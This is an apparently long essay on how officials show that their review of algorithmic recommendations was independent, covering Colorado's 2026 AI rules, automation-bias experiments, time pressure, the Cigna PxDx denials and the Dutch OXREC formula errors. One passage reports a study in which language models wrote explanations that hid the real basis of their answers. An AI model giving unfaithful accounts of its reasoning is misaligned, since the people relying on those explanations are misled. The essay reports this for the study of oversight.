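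## Recording reasons and showing that agreement was independent

A payment record looks the same whether the benefits officer read every payslip before following an algorithm's flag or clicked "agree" three seconds after opening the file. If the claimant asks for reasons, or a court asks whether a person really decided, the careful officer has to prove that her review was independent, which this record doesn't show. An independent review means that she examined substantial evidence other than the recommendation and was able, and allowed, to reach a different result.

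When an officer departs from the recommendation, her reason may be bad, but nobody will suspect her of copying the system.

### Telling careful agreement from a signature

A manager might start by counting how often each officer agrees with the system. How much this reveals depends on how often the system is correct. In the earlier example, 24.6% of flags were correct, so an officer who checks her files well should follow about one flag in four. The chance that five flags in a row are all correct is 0.246⁵, or about 1 in 1,100. An officer who has followed all of her last twenty flags has almost certainly not been checking them, unless somebody sends her only the worst cases.

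Now suppose the flags were right 99% of the time. An officer who checked everything and never made a mistake would still follow 100 flags in a row with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A perfect record of agreement would be very weak evidence against her. So the count is most useful when the system is often wrong, and even then it can't show what happened in a particular file.

For a single file, the agency needs evidence beyond a signature that the officer reviewed the case. The software can log which documents she opened and when. Such a log is easy to keep and hard to fake afterwards, but it only proves that a payslip was on the screen. A detail in her note that she could not have taken from the output, such as the week in which the man earned the disputed wages, is better evidence. A sentence explaining why the evidence against her conclusion did not persuade her is better still,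 because somebody who only wanted to agree had no reason to look for that evidence.

Even a detailed note does not prove independent review if the officer's manager has told her never to override a flag, because she was not free to reach another result.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has made this a legal question of who must prove what. *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. An output has material influence if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the statute has no general exception for decisions where a person reviews each output.

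If a manager looks at candidates' scores and then chooses the highest-scoring candidate, it is hard to know whether the score affected her choice. The rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026, quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), deal with this by a presumption. Under Rule 6.2, the law presumes that an output influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends something about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. So if a recruiter saw the score by then, the employer has to show that it did not influence the decision.

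The evidence that can rebut the presumption is mostly about the person who decided:

- She independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of her review. It can't do so if she hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

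Many real cases fall between these two. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that receives several hundred applications, ranks them with an AI tool and mainly interviews people near the top. Under the rules, an output may also have material influence if it filters or narrows what the decision-maker considers. The manager's interview notes might prove that she chose independently among the people she met, but they are no evidence about the applicants she never met, who are the most likely to ask why the employer rejected them.

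The last item on the list is odd because, although a departure shows that the output did not determine the result, the manager could have departed without reading anything. An employer that wants its records to suggest independent judgment might even encourage managers to depart occasionally, with or without a reason. Still, the rule places the burden more sensibly than a one-sided reason rule does, since it requires evidence from people who followed the system.

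The presumption decides only whether the Act's duties apply, not whether the employer discriminated or chose well. An employer that rebuts it owes a rejected candidate none of the Act's disclosures, so she may never see the evidence. Counting on a rebuttal is also risky for the employer, because the Act requires notice before the employer uses the tool, when nobody yet knows how thorough the manager's review will be. An employer would be wiser to give the notice anyway and keep the evidence.

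California defines human involvement similarly. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), the state's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

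### Notices, deadlines and a second look

When Colorado's Act applies, the statute and the adopted rules set these steps:

| When | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| Before using the system | Give clear notice of its use and explain how to get more information |
| Within 30 days of an adverse decision | Describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain the person's rights |
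| Within 15 days of a request for more information | Provide it, including details such as the system's name and version and the kinds and sources of personal data used |
| Within 10 days of a request for human review | Confirm the request |
| Within 45 days | Complete the review |

The statute sets fairly strict requirements for the review that a person can request. The reviewer must be trained for it, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the categories of data that went into it, and the main factors behind it. These are good requirements, but if she agrees with the first decision-maker, the deployer again has to show that her agreement was independent.

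Under the rules, AI also "may not assist" in this review. On its face, this bars the reviewer from asking a chatbot to summarise the file or draft her reasons. She can presumably still look at the original score, since she is expected under the statute to understand how the system produced it. The ban makes sense because a reviewer who reads only a summary depends on another system's choice of evidence and may miss a payslip that would have changed her mind.

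A deployer has to offer the review only as far as is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the relevant factors, including possible harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A deployer that refuses a review on this ground must support its refusal with specific evidence.

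Colorado's Act probably does not apply to the benefits officer. It lists decisions about public benefits among those it covers, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's department said in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The Act also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, which might include her flag. Her agency could still use the list of rebuttal evidence as a guide to what its files should contain.

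### Enforcement and the objections to the rules

As of early December 2026, the rules were adopted but not yet final. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that they first need a formal opinion from the Attorney General and become final twenty days after publication. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay or prevent enforcement. xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to file a motion asking a federal court to block the Act, though it might not file one. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, because it gives individuals no right to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a business 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties.

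Business groups thought the presumption too broad and the timetable too short. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower presumption that matched the statute and at least twelve months between the final rules and the new duties. The Attorney General's department had said it would focus on egregious and intentional violations, but Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind anyone later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that groups from banking and other industries also warned of conflicts with existing laws.

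AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, made a more specific objection to the August proposal. In high-volume lending, a score is often one input among documented policy rules, and no person analyses each application. The lender would therefore have no evidence of independent human review, even if a fixed rule rather than the score determined the outcome. This is a fair point about proof, but such a lender could provide better evidence than a hurried signature by showing that the applicant would have failed the policy rule whatever the score.

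The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its earlier *Colorado ADMT Comments*, asked the department to recognise that people can exercise independent judgment even if they frequently agree with the output. The example of the 99% accurate flag shows that this is right, so frequent agreement should not count heavily against them. But they still need some positive evidence of a review.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a comment from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, who proposed reasons specific to each decision and records of what human reviewers considered. The statute makes deployers keep records for at least three years, but its examples are technical documents such as version identifiers and logs of changes to the system. A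 deployer could keep all of these and still be unable to show that anyone opened an applicant's file.

### Whether having to justify a decision improves it

A record can prove that an officer reviewed the file, and knowing that she must justify her decision may also lead her to review it better. Experiments partly support this effect, though it depends on what she has to justify and when she finds out.

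In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not bring the same benefit. An agency that holds its officers accountable only for how many files they close should therefore not expect them to check flags more carefully.

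Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias*. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This second finding is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. It still suggests that adding a form will do little for staff who don't think anyone will read it.

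Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a much larger body of research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people decided than with the result, and it should have a legitimate reason to ask. If people already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to adopt that view. If they learn that they must justify themselves only after committing to a decision, they tend to defend it.

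These findings suggest that a benefits agency should tell officers, before they open a file, that they may have to explain how they reached their decision. If a manager complains about missed fraud in every meeting, her officers will know her views and write good reasons for stopping payments. The agency should also question some decisions that turned out well, since an officer may have read nothing and been lucky. If it questions only decisions that turned out badly, officers will learn to choose whichever option is easier to defend.

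### Four ways to build the record

An agency can ask an officer to record her own judgment before seeing the recommendation, write down contrary evidence, give a reason in her own words, or pass the file to a second reader. These procedures produce different evidence, and some also change how people decide.

A judgment that the manager records before seeing the recommendation is the most direct evidence of independence, because the recommendation can't have caused it. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) reports that one standard Colorado considered in August would have let employers use such a record to rebut the presumption. Under the adopted list, the record should still help show that the manager reviewed other information independently.

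Judging first also appears to reduce mistakes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in photographed meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing people a suggestion and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

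Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested how the timing of advice affects judgment in a setting closer to public administration. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgment.

The drawback of recording an answer first is that people may become too attached to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower. Some stubbornness does little harm when a flag is wrong three times in four, but it could make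 decisions worse when the system is more accurate than its users.

If the benefits officer receives only flagged claims, she already knows, before reading a claim, that it was flagged. The agency could hide the flag and mix in some unflagged claims, but then she would spend part of her day on claims that are almost all correct. The agency could save that time by instead hiding the list of factors behind the flag until she has written down what the payslips show. She would still know that the claim was flagged, but she wouldn't know why until then.

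Recording contrary evidence suits cases where the officer already knows the recommendation. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people judged evidence about capital punishment less one-sidedly when they asked themselves what they would have thought if the same study had reached the opposite result. Telling people to be fair and unbiased helped much less. In the benefits office, "What is the best evidence that this claim is correct?" will probably work better than "Have you considered all the evidence?", since an officer can tick yes to the second without thinking. Some claims have no evidence on one side, so the form has to let the officer enter "none found" and record where she looked.

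A free-text reason is easy to introduce and can capture facts that the form's designers did not anticipate. On its own, it is weaker evidence than a judgment recorded before the officer sees the flag, because the officer writes it afterwards and may be defending a decision to follow the flag. Its value depends on whether it contains facts that somebody can check.

A second reader gives the strongest protection if she reads the payslips before she sees the flag or her colleague's conclusion. If she sees both at the start, two people may sign the file without either having reviewed the case. A second reader also doubles the labour, so few agencies could afford one for every case.

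For the benefits claim, I would combine hidden factors with a short free-text note that must mention contrary evidence, and use second readers only when the officer is unsure or the claimant could lose a lot. Nobody seems to have tested that combination, so an agency that adopts it should measure whether its officers make fewer mistakes.

### How records fail

The most common failure is probably a stock phrase such as "I have reviewed all available information and agree with the assessment", which may be true but would be just as true of any other file. A supervisor can test for this by putting another claimant's name at the top of the note. If the note still makes sense, it contains no reason for this particular decision. Longer notes don't help much, because officers can paste a long paragraph as easily as a short one.

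Reasons invented afterwards are harder to detect, partly because the person who gives them may be sincere. When the pilots in the 1998 study described their decisions, they tended to remember warning signs that had not been there. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked for reasons. In about three-quarters of the swapped trials, people did not notice. They then explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, and some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had. An officer who writes her note a week later may likewise describe a review that she believes she carried out but did not.

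English courts have long been suspicious of reasons given after a decision. In *Ermakov* (1996), a housing officer gave the court a different reason from the one in the council's decision letter. The Court of Appeal refused to uphold the decision on the new ground, because later evidence may clarify the original reasons but should not normally replace them. The same caution is sensible for an agency's internal notes, so software should record the time of each entry and keep the earlier version when somebody edits it.

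Software can also make an honest record impossible. Suppose the form lets the officer choose only between "undeclared income", "change of address" and "failure to provide documents". If one of the man's employers paid late, none of these is right. She will pick the closest, and he will receive a letter accusing him of something he didn't do. If the developer later uses those entries as training data, the model will learn that claims with late wages involve undeclared income. A menu is useful for counting cases, but the form also needs a box for other reasons, and somebody should read what officers write in it. If the same reason turns up every week, the agency should add it to the menu.

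AI-written reasons combine several of these failures. An officer can give a chatbot the file and the result and get a well-organised explanation in seconds. It will include names, dates and amounts, so it will pass the test that catches stock phrases. But the reason it gives, though plausible, may never have occurred to the officer. The chatbot could probably write an equally fluent note for the opposite decision, so the note is weak evidence of why she decided as she did.

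Copying the explanation that came with a recommendation is no safer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) reports that models given example questions whose right answer was always option A tended to choose A for new questions too, but wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. An officer who copies such an explanation may misstate how the model reached its recommendation, and she would not be recording her own reasoning.

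In *AQHIQ c. Santé Québec*, a Quebec court set aside an arbitration award after the arbitrator used AI for the reasons. Such a case harms the parties, who have already argued their dispute once and are left without a valid decision. People who submit a dispute to an arbitrator, or a claim to an official, are entitled to that person's judgment, and AI-written reasons make it very hard to tell whether they received it.

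If the officer has made her decision and dictates her reasons, she can let a program correct the spelling, because the reasons are still hers. The problem arises when the program adds a ground she had not considered. An agency that allows such tools should at least keep her original words with the edited version. In a review under Colorado's rules, though, even help with the wording seems risky.

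### Two records of the same decision

In one version of the benefits case, the officer telephones the employers and learns that the cleaner has a regular second job that he never declared. She stops the payment, as the flag suggested. This is a poor record of that decision:

> Claim flagged as probably wrong. I reviewed the file and considered all the evidence. I agree with the system's assessment. Payment stopped.

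Everything in it might be true, but an officer who had opened nothing could have written the same words. An adequate record, with invented details, might read as follows:

> I knew the system had flagged this claim, but I read the payslips and the employers' reports before opening its list of factors. The claimant declared €900 for April, which matches the payslips he sent. His employers reported €1,260, and the extra €360 comes from his second employer. Late wages could have explained the gap, so I telephoned that employer's payroll office on 12 May. They said the €360 was for a separate evening job that he has done every week since January, and that he earned all of it in April. They sent me the payslip. I wrote to the claimant the same day with these figures and asked for his account by 26 May. I telephoned on 20 and 25 May and left messages, but he has not replied. Wages count in the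 month he earned them, and we may stop payment if he did not declare them. I am stopping it on that ground. The flag was based on the same wage gap, so I have not counted it as further evidence. I will reconsider if he shows that he declared this job or that the wages are not his.

The officer could falsify the second record, but would risk being caught because the employer can confirm or deny the call, the agency has a copy of the letter, and the software logs when the officer opened each document. The note also helps the claimant challenge a mistake. If the payroll office confused him with another cleaner, he can see which €360 to dispute and what evidence would help.

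The paragraph on late wages shows most clearly that she was not merely agreeing with the flag. She looked for an innocent explanation, learned that it was wrong, and recorded how she found out. If the payroll office had told her that the man earned the €360 in March, the same inquiry would have led her to depart from the flag.

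## Reviewing recommendations under time pressure

An officer needs time to read payslips and call employers before she can write a good record of her reasons. Suppose the benefits agency gives her 60 flagged claims in a 7.5-hour working day, which leaves 7.5 minutes for each. If an independent review takes 20 minutes, she can review 22 claims and won't get to the other 38.

She still has to do something about those 38. If flags are right 24.6% of the time, as in the earlier example, about 29 of the 38 claims are correct and nine are wrong. If she stops all 38 payments, 29 people a day lose income they are entitled to. If she lets all the payments continue, the agency keeps paying about nine wrong claims. If she postpones them, 760 claims will be waiting after 20 working days. A proper review of all 60 would take 20 hours, which is a day's work for nearly three officers.

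The officer can give reasons for the 22 decisions she reviewed. For the rest, she can say what she did about the payment, but all she knows about the claim is that the system flagged it. The manager who assigned 60 claims to one officer has to explain why nobody had time to review the others, but those claimants can't be given reasons until someone reads their files.

She could instead spend 7.5 minutes on every claim. Whether that is better depends on what she can check in that time and on how people use advice when in a hurry.

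### Experiments on hurried decisions

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The main experiment had 316 participants, some of whom saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, while others saw no timer. The score gave half marks for the second-best medicine.

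| When the advice appeared | Score without / with timer | Seconds per puzzle without / with timer | Followed wrong or second-best advice without / with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | Not applicable |
| Before the person answered | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When the advice came first, people under time pressure followed much more bad advice, but their scores barely fell. The advice alone would have scored about 70%, while hurried people without it scored only 51%, so relying on it helped them when it was good. A manager who looked only at accuracy would not notice that people were checking the advice less.

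In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people each worked both with and without a timer, and over-reliance did not rise significantly under time pressure. Participants who had worked with a timer tended to keep working fast after it was removed, which may have hidden the effect. If officers do the same, they will not immediately return to careful review when their workload eases.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When advice came before their own inspection, the shorter time reduced their performance as much as it did for people without advice. Advice that came after the inspection prevented that loss. This seems to favour showing advice second, whereas Swaroop and colleagues found that showing it first saved more time at similar accuracy. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a person can check a logic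 puzzle line by line but may not see a knife in an X-ray.

Time pressure can also make people stick with whichever came first, the system's prediction or their own answer, so it doesn't always increase reliance on the system. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier studies. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, people saw a prediction at the start, and those with less time were less able to move away from it when it was wrong. In Cao and colleagues' study, people answered before seeing the advice, and those with less time were more likely to keep their own answer and ignore the advice.

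Relying more on the system is sometimes the right response to having less time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After a first answer, participants saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time. After the advice, accuracy rose from about 63% to 78% when participants had two seconds to look, and from about 68% to 80% when they had ten. Participants also changed their answers more often when they had less time. They would have been even more accurate if they had always agreed with the system.

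However, they also abandoned correct answers when the system was wrong. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in this under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a result by Rice and Keller (2009) that is consistent with the face-matching gains. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under pressure complied with it and did as well or better.

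Time pressure affects professionals too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. Their reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). Wrong advice turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. That comparison is rough because it rests on so few cases. Overall, participants were still more accurate with the AI than without it.

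In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and had either 12 or 25 seconds for each decision. A more transparent system, which put more information on the screen, helped them judge its advice but didn't make up for the harm from the shorter limit. However, *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer resisted wrong advice more often but also ignored more right advice.

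For the benefits officer, how often the flag is right matters more than these differences between experiments. Someone with two seconds to compare faces should usually follow a system that is right 92% of the time. But if three in four flags are wrong, an officer with no time to open the file should not stop the payment.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged a claim for denial if the diagnosis wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the procedure. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

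Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at an average of 1.2 seconds each, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. According to company records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she did nothing else for 40 working days of 7.5 hours, she had about nine seconds per claim. Cigna knew how fast its medical directors were working because it sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

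Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the blood test is how a deficiency is found. An outside reviewer read the medical record and overturned the decision, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

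Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. It also said that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. That fairly answers the charge that PxDx keeps patients from treatment, although a patient may still have to pay the bill. But it also means that no patient's health required a decision within seconds. Alan Muney, who helped develop PxDx, said that reviewing each rejection manually would require hiring many more medical directors. Cigna had previously just paid cheap claims because a proper review could cost more than the test.

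Muney argued that the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If a policy excluded a test for certain diagnoses, a match against a list might be enough reason to deny the claim. But whether a test is medically necessary for this patient is a clinical question, and the list contains nothing about the patient's bone pain.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) quotes their claim that Cigna wrongly delegated its duty to evaluate claims to PxDx. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports their further claim that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory". NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that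 the judge let the case continue on 31 March 2025. Courthouse News adds that he dismissed three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed that month, the parties proposed a schedule in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would last until March 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

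### Laws on who decides medical necessity

When the article appeared, California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. The state's former insurance commissioner told ProPublica that reviews lasting seconds would hardly comply. Maryland's rules require objective and flexible review, and the state's regulator said that a medical director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to meet them.

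Some states have since made the duty more explicit. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

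Neither law sets a minimum number of minutes. That is sensible because some files are short, but a doctor could open each file for ten seconds and claim to have reviewed it. Colorado's rules on automated decisions address this problem more directly by taking into account whether the reviewer had the time reasonably necessary. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover many American workers.

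### Medical emergencies

A trauma doctor who has to decide within a minute whether an injured child needs blood is in a different position from a Cigna reviewer, because waiting could kill the patient.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 simulated cases. Participants heard a report of about 90 seconds and had 30 more seconds to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display summarised the findings, in others it also gave a recommendation, and in the rest they had no support. The recommendations were right 75% of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. The summary alone made no significant difference, but the study didn't establish that adding the recommendation was better than giving the summary alone. All participants worked under time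 pressure, so the experiment can't show how they would have used the advice with more time. In about a third of decisions, clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Some worried that they could face legal consequences for ignoring a recommendation.

Negligence law makes some allowance for time pressure. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats an unexpected emergency that requires a rapid response as one factor in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. English courts do much the same. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), which concerned a premature baby who received too much oxygen, Lord Justice Mustill said that if an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once, a court should not lightly treat one mistake as negligence.

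The doctor must still do what a reasonably careful doctor would do in those seconds. The allowance also generally doesn't protect someone whose own negligence created the emergency. An agency that gives an officer 60 files every morning can't treat the resulting time pressure as a sudden emergency.

The emergency also does not excuse the hospital from work it could have done earlier. The hospital had months to find out how often the system is right about injured children and to tell its doctors when to rely on the system.

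### Seconds-long checks of military targets

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The report said that staff often checked only that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

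The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own orders. No court has tested either account.

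If the sources are right, the check could not have caught men wrongly marked as militants, because it only confirmed that the target was male. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and soldiers under fire may have only seconds. But a long list of names doesn't by itself make any one attack urgent. If the military's account is right, its analysts should have evidence that they verified the targets, and someone outside the targeting unit should be able to examine it, even if it must be kept from the public.

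### Whether haste is an excuse

It would be unfair to blame the officer for not reading 38 files she had no time to open, but her lack of time does not justify the decision. A claimant whose payment stopped without a reason has still lost his rent money. The officer has less of an excuse if she signs a note saying she reviewed his file. She should mark the claim as unreviewed and tell her manager how many such claims she has.

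On a second view, the duty falls on whoever set the workload. This is right about the duty to provide enough time, since the officer can't hire colleagues or raise the system's cut-off score. But a manager who has not read the file can't give the claimant reasons either, so the manager's duty has to include arranging for somebody to read it before the payment stops.

The agency could also set some reasons in advance and check the results later. If comparing a claimant's payslips with his declaration takes three minutes, the officer can do it for all 60 claims in 180 minutes. In the earlier example, 22.5% of flagged claims had a mismatch, so she would find 13 or 14 among the 60. Reviewing those in full, at 20 minutes each, would take about 270 minutes, which just fills the rest of her day. She lets the other payments continue and records the matching payslips as the reason. About four of those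 claims will be wrong, and the agency can look for them by reviewing a sample afterwards.

This works because the short check is informative and the agency can usually correct a mistaken payment later. The officer must also remain free to examine an unusual claim even if its payslips match. In an emergency room, a protocol that states when to follow the system could serve the same purpose if staff review the case the next day. Later review is much less helpful to a patient who has already had the wrong operation, and it can't help a person who has been killed by mistake.

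The remaining option is to rule out the system for that decision. A complete ban would sacrifice some benefits, since the trauma clinicians did better with recommendations even though a quarter of them were wrong. It makes more sense to ban the system only for decisions that do serious harm, can wait, and go to a reviewer who has no time for a useful check. An insurer could let software approve routine claims immediately but not deny one as medically unnecessary until a doctor has read the file. The benefits agency could keep its flags but continue every payment until an officer has reviewed the claim. It would lose some money on wrong claims, and could compare that loss with the cost of hiring more officers.

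## Tracing an error through data, training, deployment and use

When the benefits agency finds that it stopped payment on a correct claim, its managers will probably look at the officer first, because her name is on the decision. She may well have made a mistake. But an employer may also have reported the wrong wages, the developer may have trained the model on bad records, or somebody at the agency may have set the cut-off score too low. Investigators have to check all of these, and they have to save the evidence before anyone fixes anything.

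### Saving the evidence and reproducing the output

Investigators need five things as they stood when the officer decided:

- the inputs, meaning every fact about the claimant that the system used
- the version of the model, with its settings and cut-off score
- the output, which for a chatbot includes the prompt and the full answer
- the screen, including the order in which the officer saw things
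- the action, meaning which documents she opened, what she wrote and what she did about the payment

Staff can destroy the inputs while trying to help. If the employer corrects its report a week later and the agency overwrites the old figure, the file will show no wage gap, and nobody will be able to tell why the system flagged the claim.

The next step is to run the saved inputs through the saved version. If the output differs from the original, something is missing. Perhaps another version was running that day, or the system has some randomness, as chatbots usually do. If the output is the same, the investigators have the right materials, but they don't yet know that the software works properly, because faulty software can produce the same wrong output each time. They also have to use the developer's specification to work out independently what the output should have been.

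Probation services in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 they had used OXREC, a formula from Oxford University that estimates a person's chance of reoffending from thirteen facts, such as age, income and drug use. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security compared the services' software with the published formula. The software swapped the calculations for people in prison and people outside it, and gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The Inspectorate used the version history, code and design documents to establish that both faults dated from 2018. Rerunning an old case in that software would have produced the same wrong number.

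Once investigators can reproduce the output and have checked the calculation, they go through the stages in order. At each stage they change one thing, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the harm would still have happened.

| Stage | Evidence of a fault | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Record about the person | An entry disagrees with its source, such as a payslip | Correct the entry and rerun the same version |
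| Training data and target | The model predicts its target well but not what staff need to know, or its errors cluster in a group that is rare in the training data | Retrain on a better target or better records, then rescore the case |
| Hand-written rule | The inputs are true and the software follows the rule, but the law does not support the result | Apply the legal rule by hand |
| Testing | Outsiders cannot match the developer's figures, or nobody tested cases like this one | Ask what a proper test would have revealed, and whether the deployer would have acted on it |
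| Installation | The deployer's formula, definitions or cut-off differ from the ones the developer tested | Rerun the case with the intended ones |
| Display | The output is right but staff misread it | Show the same output to other staff on a clearer screen |
| Human decision | Contrary evidence was within reach, and the decision-maker missed or misjudged it | Give the file to colleagues who don't know how it ended |

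Testing is an odd item on the list, since a missing test doesn't produce a wrong flag. It only leaves a wrong flag undiscovered.

### False records, and true records used wrongly

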